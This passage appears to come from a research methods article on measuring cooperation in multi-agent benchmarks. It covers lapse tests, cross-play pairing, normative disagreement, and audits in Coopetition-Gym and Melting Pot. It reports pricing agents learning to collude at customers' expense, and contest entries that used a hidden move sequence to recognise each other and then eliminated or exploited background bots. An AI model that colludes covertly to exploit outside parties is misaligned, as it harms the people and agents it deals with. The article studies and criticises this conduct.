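3. The researcher repeats the episode with the same seed but without the cut, and subtracts one path of contributions from the other. The difference during and just after the cut is the policy's response. The recovery time is the number of steps after the partner's return until the difference stays below, say, 5% of the endowment.
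4. The researcher repeats the test with a small cut, and with a rise instead of a cut.
5. The researcher records one response and one recovery time per training run and condition.

Some episodes will end early because trust collapses. The researcher should count such an ending as a failure to recover, not as missing data.

### Retaliation that has no target

A drop in cooperation followed by a recovery can look like punishment and forgiveness even when it has a simpler cause. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) examined learning agents that set prices for two competing sellers. The sellers cooperate by keeping prices high, at their customers' expense. Earlier, economists had forced one trained agent to cut its price for a single period, and the rival cut its own price before both returned to the high level. Many took this as evidence that the agents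 had learned to punish.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of agents, froze them and found the same result. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. Then they forced one agent to raise its price, which a rival has no reason to punish. The rival still cut its price in 960 pairs.

The agents' limited observations explain this. Each agent sees only the two previous prices, and each price comes from a list of 15, so there are 225 possible situations. Two frozen policies without randomness follow a fixed path from each situation. In 914 pairs, all 225 paths led to the same price or the same repeating cycle of prices, so the sellers would have returned there after any disturbance. Even pairs with random, untrained policies returned in 70% of trials, though they took almost three times as long.

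Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested incentives directly in two further ways. First, they paired trained agents with a scripted seller that kept its price high until it was undercut, then punished forever. Within four periods, 77% of the agents had undercut it and lost a profitable arrangement. Second, they calculated the best possible plan against each frozen partner. A one-period price cut didn't raise profits in 92% of pairs, but the best plan raised them by 17.5% on average. A hand-written policy the same size as the agents' policies retaliated for exactly the five periods in which a scripted rival undercut it, so the agents could have represented a real punishment rule.

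These agents learned with lookup tables, and neural networks may behave differently. But the forced price rise is an easy control to run and works for any learner, which is why the procedure above includes a rise. A policy that contributes less after both a cut and a rise by its partner is reacting to the disturbance, so its response to the cut isn't evidence of reciprocity.

### Pairing agents that did not train together

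The same study shows how much cooperation can depend on a familiar partner. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, pairs that had trained together averaged 0.669. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents from different training runs, which differed only in their random seeds, the average fell to 0.134.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, had found a similar breakdown and attributed it to each agent overfitting to its particular partner. Agents that observed only their own last price, and not their rival's, stayed cooperative with new partners under some market conditions. But these agents can't reciprocate, because they don't observe what their partners do. A benchmark therefore needs the lapse test as well as tests with new partners.

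Pairing trained policies takes little compute because it requires no new training. In a two-player Coopetition-Gym game, 15 suitable algorithms with seven seeds each give 105 trained policies per seat, which makes 11,025 possible pairs. Of these, 105 trained together, 630 combine different seeds of one algorithm, and 10,290 combine different algorithms. Running one 100-step episode per pair takes about 1.1 million steps in total, roughly as many as a single long training run. Each policy should keep the seat it trained in, because the players' roles can differ.

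The drop in total payoff when agents switch from familiar partners to partners from different seeds measures how much an algorithm relies on habits that one pair happened to develop. Pairing different algorithms shows which one exploits the other, if the researcher reports each side's payoff separately. The 42 pairs that one algorithm forms across its seven seeds are not independent, since each run appears in 12 of them, so a bootstrap should resample runs rather than pairs.

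*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) treats the choice of which agent to deploy as a game in which each player picks a pretrained policy and a way of adapting it. When sellers had different costs, sensible choices in this game suppressed much of the collusion that earlier studies had found when both sides used identical algorithms. A policy with an excellent self-play score on a benchmark may therefore be one nobody would pick once they know what others might use.

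### Cooperative outcomes that agents value differently

Separately trained agents can fail to cooperate even if each is willing to. The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious way to cooperate, but the repeated game that Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues studied in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* has several. Two players choose between Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1; if both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each; and if they choose differently, both get nothing. Always choosing Bach gives the highest total, always choosing Stravinsky gives equal payoffs, and alternating gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product. Each outcome is best by some reasonable standard of fairness or welfare.

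Over 40 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents that had trained together averaged 2.69 and 1.34 per round. Pairs from different runs averaged 1.30 and 0.70, about half as much. Stastny and colleagues also tested a learned version of tit-for-tat, which cooperates according to a chosen standard and punishes departures from it:

| Standards of the two agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise the total, separate runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
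| Both avoid inequality, separate runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the last row, each agent treats the other's version of cooperation as defection. Punishment protects an agent from exploitation, but here it keeps both in the worst outcome. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) reports the same pattern across more games. Separately trained agents typically cooperated when there was one cooperative equilibrium. When there were several, performance fell mildly if the agents had the same standard and sharply if they had different ones.

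Making agents more flexible only partly solves the problem. Stastny and colleagues describe a protocol in which each agent announces the standards it accepts, and the pair picks one that both accept. An agent that accepts either standard avoids the breakdown, but its partner can then insist on the one it prefers.

The same problem can arise in Coopetition-Gym. In team production, under the published formula, efforts of 50, 50, 37 and 0 are an equilibrium, and so are 0, 37, 50 and 50. Each member would earn more as the idle one. If a new team takes its first two agents from a team playing the second equilibrium and its last two from a team playing the first, the efforts are 0, 37, 37 and 0. The average payoff drops from 161 to about 109, even though no agent has become less cooperative. A low score with unfamiliar partners can therefore mean exploitation, punishment or mismatch, and the researcher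 has to look at the contributions to tell them apart.

### Melting Pot's unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot builds unfamiliar partners into its score. The researcher submits a focal population, the trained agents under test, and the benchmark mixes them with a background population of bots they have never met. In resident mode, focal agents are the majority and have to cope with a few newcomers. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to fit in. If m of the N players are focal, the score is their average return:

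focal return = (sum of the returns of the m focal agents) / m

The bots include unconditional cooperators, free-riders and several kinds of reciprocator, some of which forgive one or two defections before retaliating permanently. A policy that does well only with policies like itself should therefore lose points.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that tested this scoring. More than 600 participants in over 100 teams trained agents for four games with 7 to 16 players: a prisoner's dilemma arena, the river-cleaning game Clean Up, a berry-planting game and a contest over territory. The organisers rescaled scores so that 1 matched the best earlier baseline.

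| Stage | Test scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 hidden ones | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | 51 hidden | 80 | 23 | 8 |

The teams had ten days to adjust their agents using scores from almost a quarter of the final test's scenarios, so the test was not completely new to them.

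The winning entry used separate hand-written rules for each game, refined by watching where they failed, and no learning. Other entries that beat the baseline used reinforcement learning with modified rewards, a team method based on VDN, or imitation combined with reinforcement learning.

The 95% intervals of the top teams barely overlapped. In the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the organisers also recalculated the scores with the interquartile mean over episodes. The ranking stayed the same, but the scores were much closer. Both checks cover only the submitted agents, so they don't show whether a team's method would win again with new seeds.

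### What focal return missed

Trivedi and colleagues wanted to reward agents that achieve their goals in ways that promote everyone's welfare, but focal return leaves out the background population's returns. Using the interquartile mean doesn't correct this either. Teams with high focal returns often left the background population with low ones, and the problem was worst among the hand-written entries.

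Under the winners' rules for the territory game, focal agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots, then targeted any neighbour that didn't perform the same sequence, since it had to be a bot. In one recorded episode, two focal agents eliminated the only bot and divided the territory between them. In Clean Up, some focal agents lined up to recognise each other, cleaned just enough to make reciprocating bots start cleaning, and then only ate apples. The contest was designed to test whether agents could adapt to strangers, and these agents did so in order to exploit them.

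Another weakness, hidden by the average over four games, was that the top two teams excelled in a few games and did very badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have ranked teams within each game and used several measures of welfare.

Group totals would reveal much of the harm, but a more direct measure compares the bots' average return with what they would have earned if another bot had replaced each focal agent. In the joint project, a visiting keeper earns a higher focal return than a visiting matcher if the background partner always contributes. That partner would earn 1,500 with another contributor. It earns the same with the matcher but only 750 with the keeper. Reporting this effect next to the focal return would have revealed the harm done by the winning strategy in the territory game, without any new episodes of the focal agents.

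*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a later contest for language-model agents, with design changes that would also suit learning algorithms. The contest hid the details of the final situations as well as the partners, so participants could not write rules for a known map. Participants submitted only the code around a language model, so differences between models did not affect the comparison. After the entries were ranked against background agents, the top five also played each other. Such a round would show whether two winners that both exploit background agents can still cooperate with each other.

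### What Coopetition-Gym's audits cover

Coopetition-Gym's evaluation protocol includes an exploitation rate and a count of recoveries from broken trust, but its standard script calculates neither. The script also takes all the actions from a single policy, so it cannot pair that policy with an unfamiliar partner. However, Pant and Yu ran two separate audits of behaviour.

The static audit has 1,056 experiments. In each, all players contribute the same fixed share of their endowments, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points. At shares of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, one player then halves its contribution while the others keep theirs. Pant and Yu call the result exploitative if that player gains and the others lose. They ran the audit for 18 policies, but it replaces every policy's actions with fixed ones, so all 18 gave the same classifications. The experiments so contain at most 60 distinct cases,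 one for each combination of 20 games and three seeds.

The temporal audit has 60 experiments, in which every player starts from a contribution of 50%. One player then defects throughout, early, late, only in the last step, or gradually over the last fifth of the episode. None of the 504 tests of sudden late defection was exploitative, but gradual defection was exploitative in six games, with gains of 0.004% to 0.41%. Two counts need checking against the released data, because nine switching points in 60 experiments make 540 tests, not 504, and an appendix describes the six cases as combinations of game and seed instead of games.

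The published payoffs suggest why sudden defection fails. In the basic two-player game with endowments of 100, each player earns 144.9 per step if both contribute 50. A player that stops contributing earns only 100, so if defection in the audit means contributing nothing, the defector ends up worse off. A player that cuts its contribution to 25 earns 151.6, a gain of 4.7%, while its partner's payoff falls to 140.1. The late-defection tests do not cover this kind of partial defection.

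This could also explain the small gains from gradual decline, which Pant and Yu attribute to thresholds in the games' sanctions. Even without sanctions, a player that slides from 50 to 0 passes through the profitable range and then drops below it. In the basic game, a slide that reaches zero in the last step lowers the episode's payoff by 0.03%, while one that stops a step short of zero raises it by 0.28%.

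Pant and Yu also infer that trained policies do not exploit these switching points, and that timed exploitation can't explain ISAC's lead over the loyalty reference. The audits can't support either conclusion, because no trained policy chose an action in them. Pant and Yu acknowledge that learned strategies outside the fixed patterns remain untested.

Fixed partners can also make exploitation look less profitable than it is. In the free-riding equilibrium of team production, a member that stops working earns 160 instead of 161 if the others don't react, so the audit treats the defection as harmless. But trained partners may have learned to make up for missing effort. If they raise their efforts from 34.2 to 45.7 each, the idle member earns 196 and the others' earnings drop to 150.

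Freezing a trained policy and retraining its partner, as in the earlier check for stable cooperation, also tests whether the policy is exploitable. The policy is exploitable if the new partner earns more than the original did and the frozen policy earns less. Failure to find such a partner is weaker evidence, since a better learner might still succeed. To test whether the policy exploits others, a researcher can pair it with an unconditional cooperator and see whether it contributes less than it did with its training partner. For ISAC, with seven seeds, nine two-player games and both seats, the first test takes 126 training runs, which would cost roughly $130 at the study's estimated price per learning run, while the second requires no further training.
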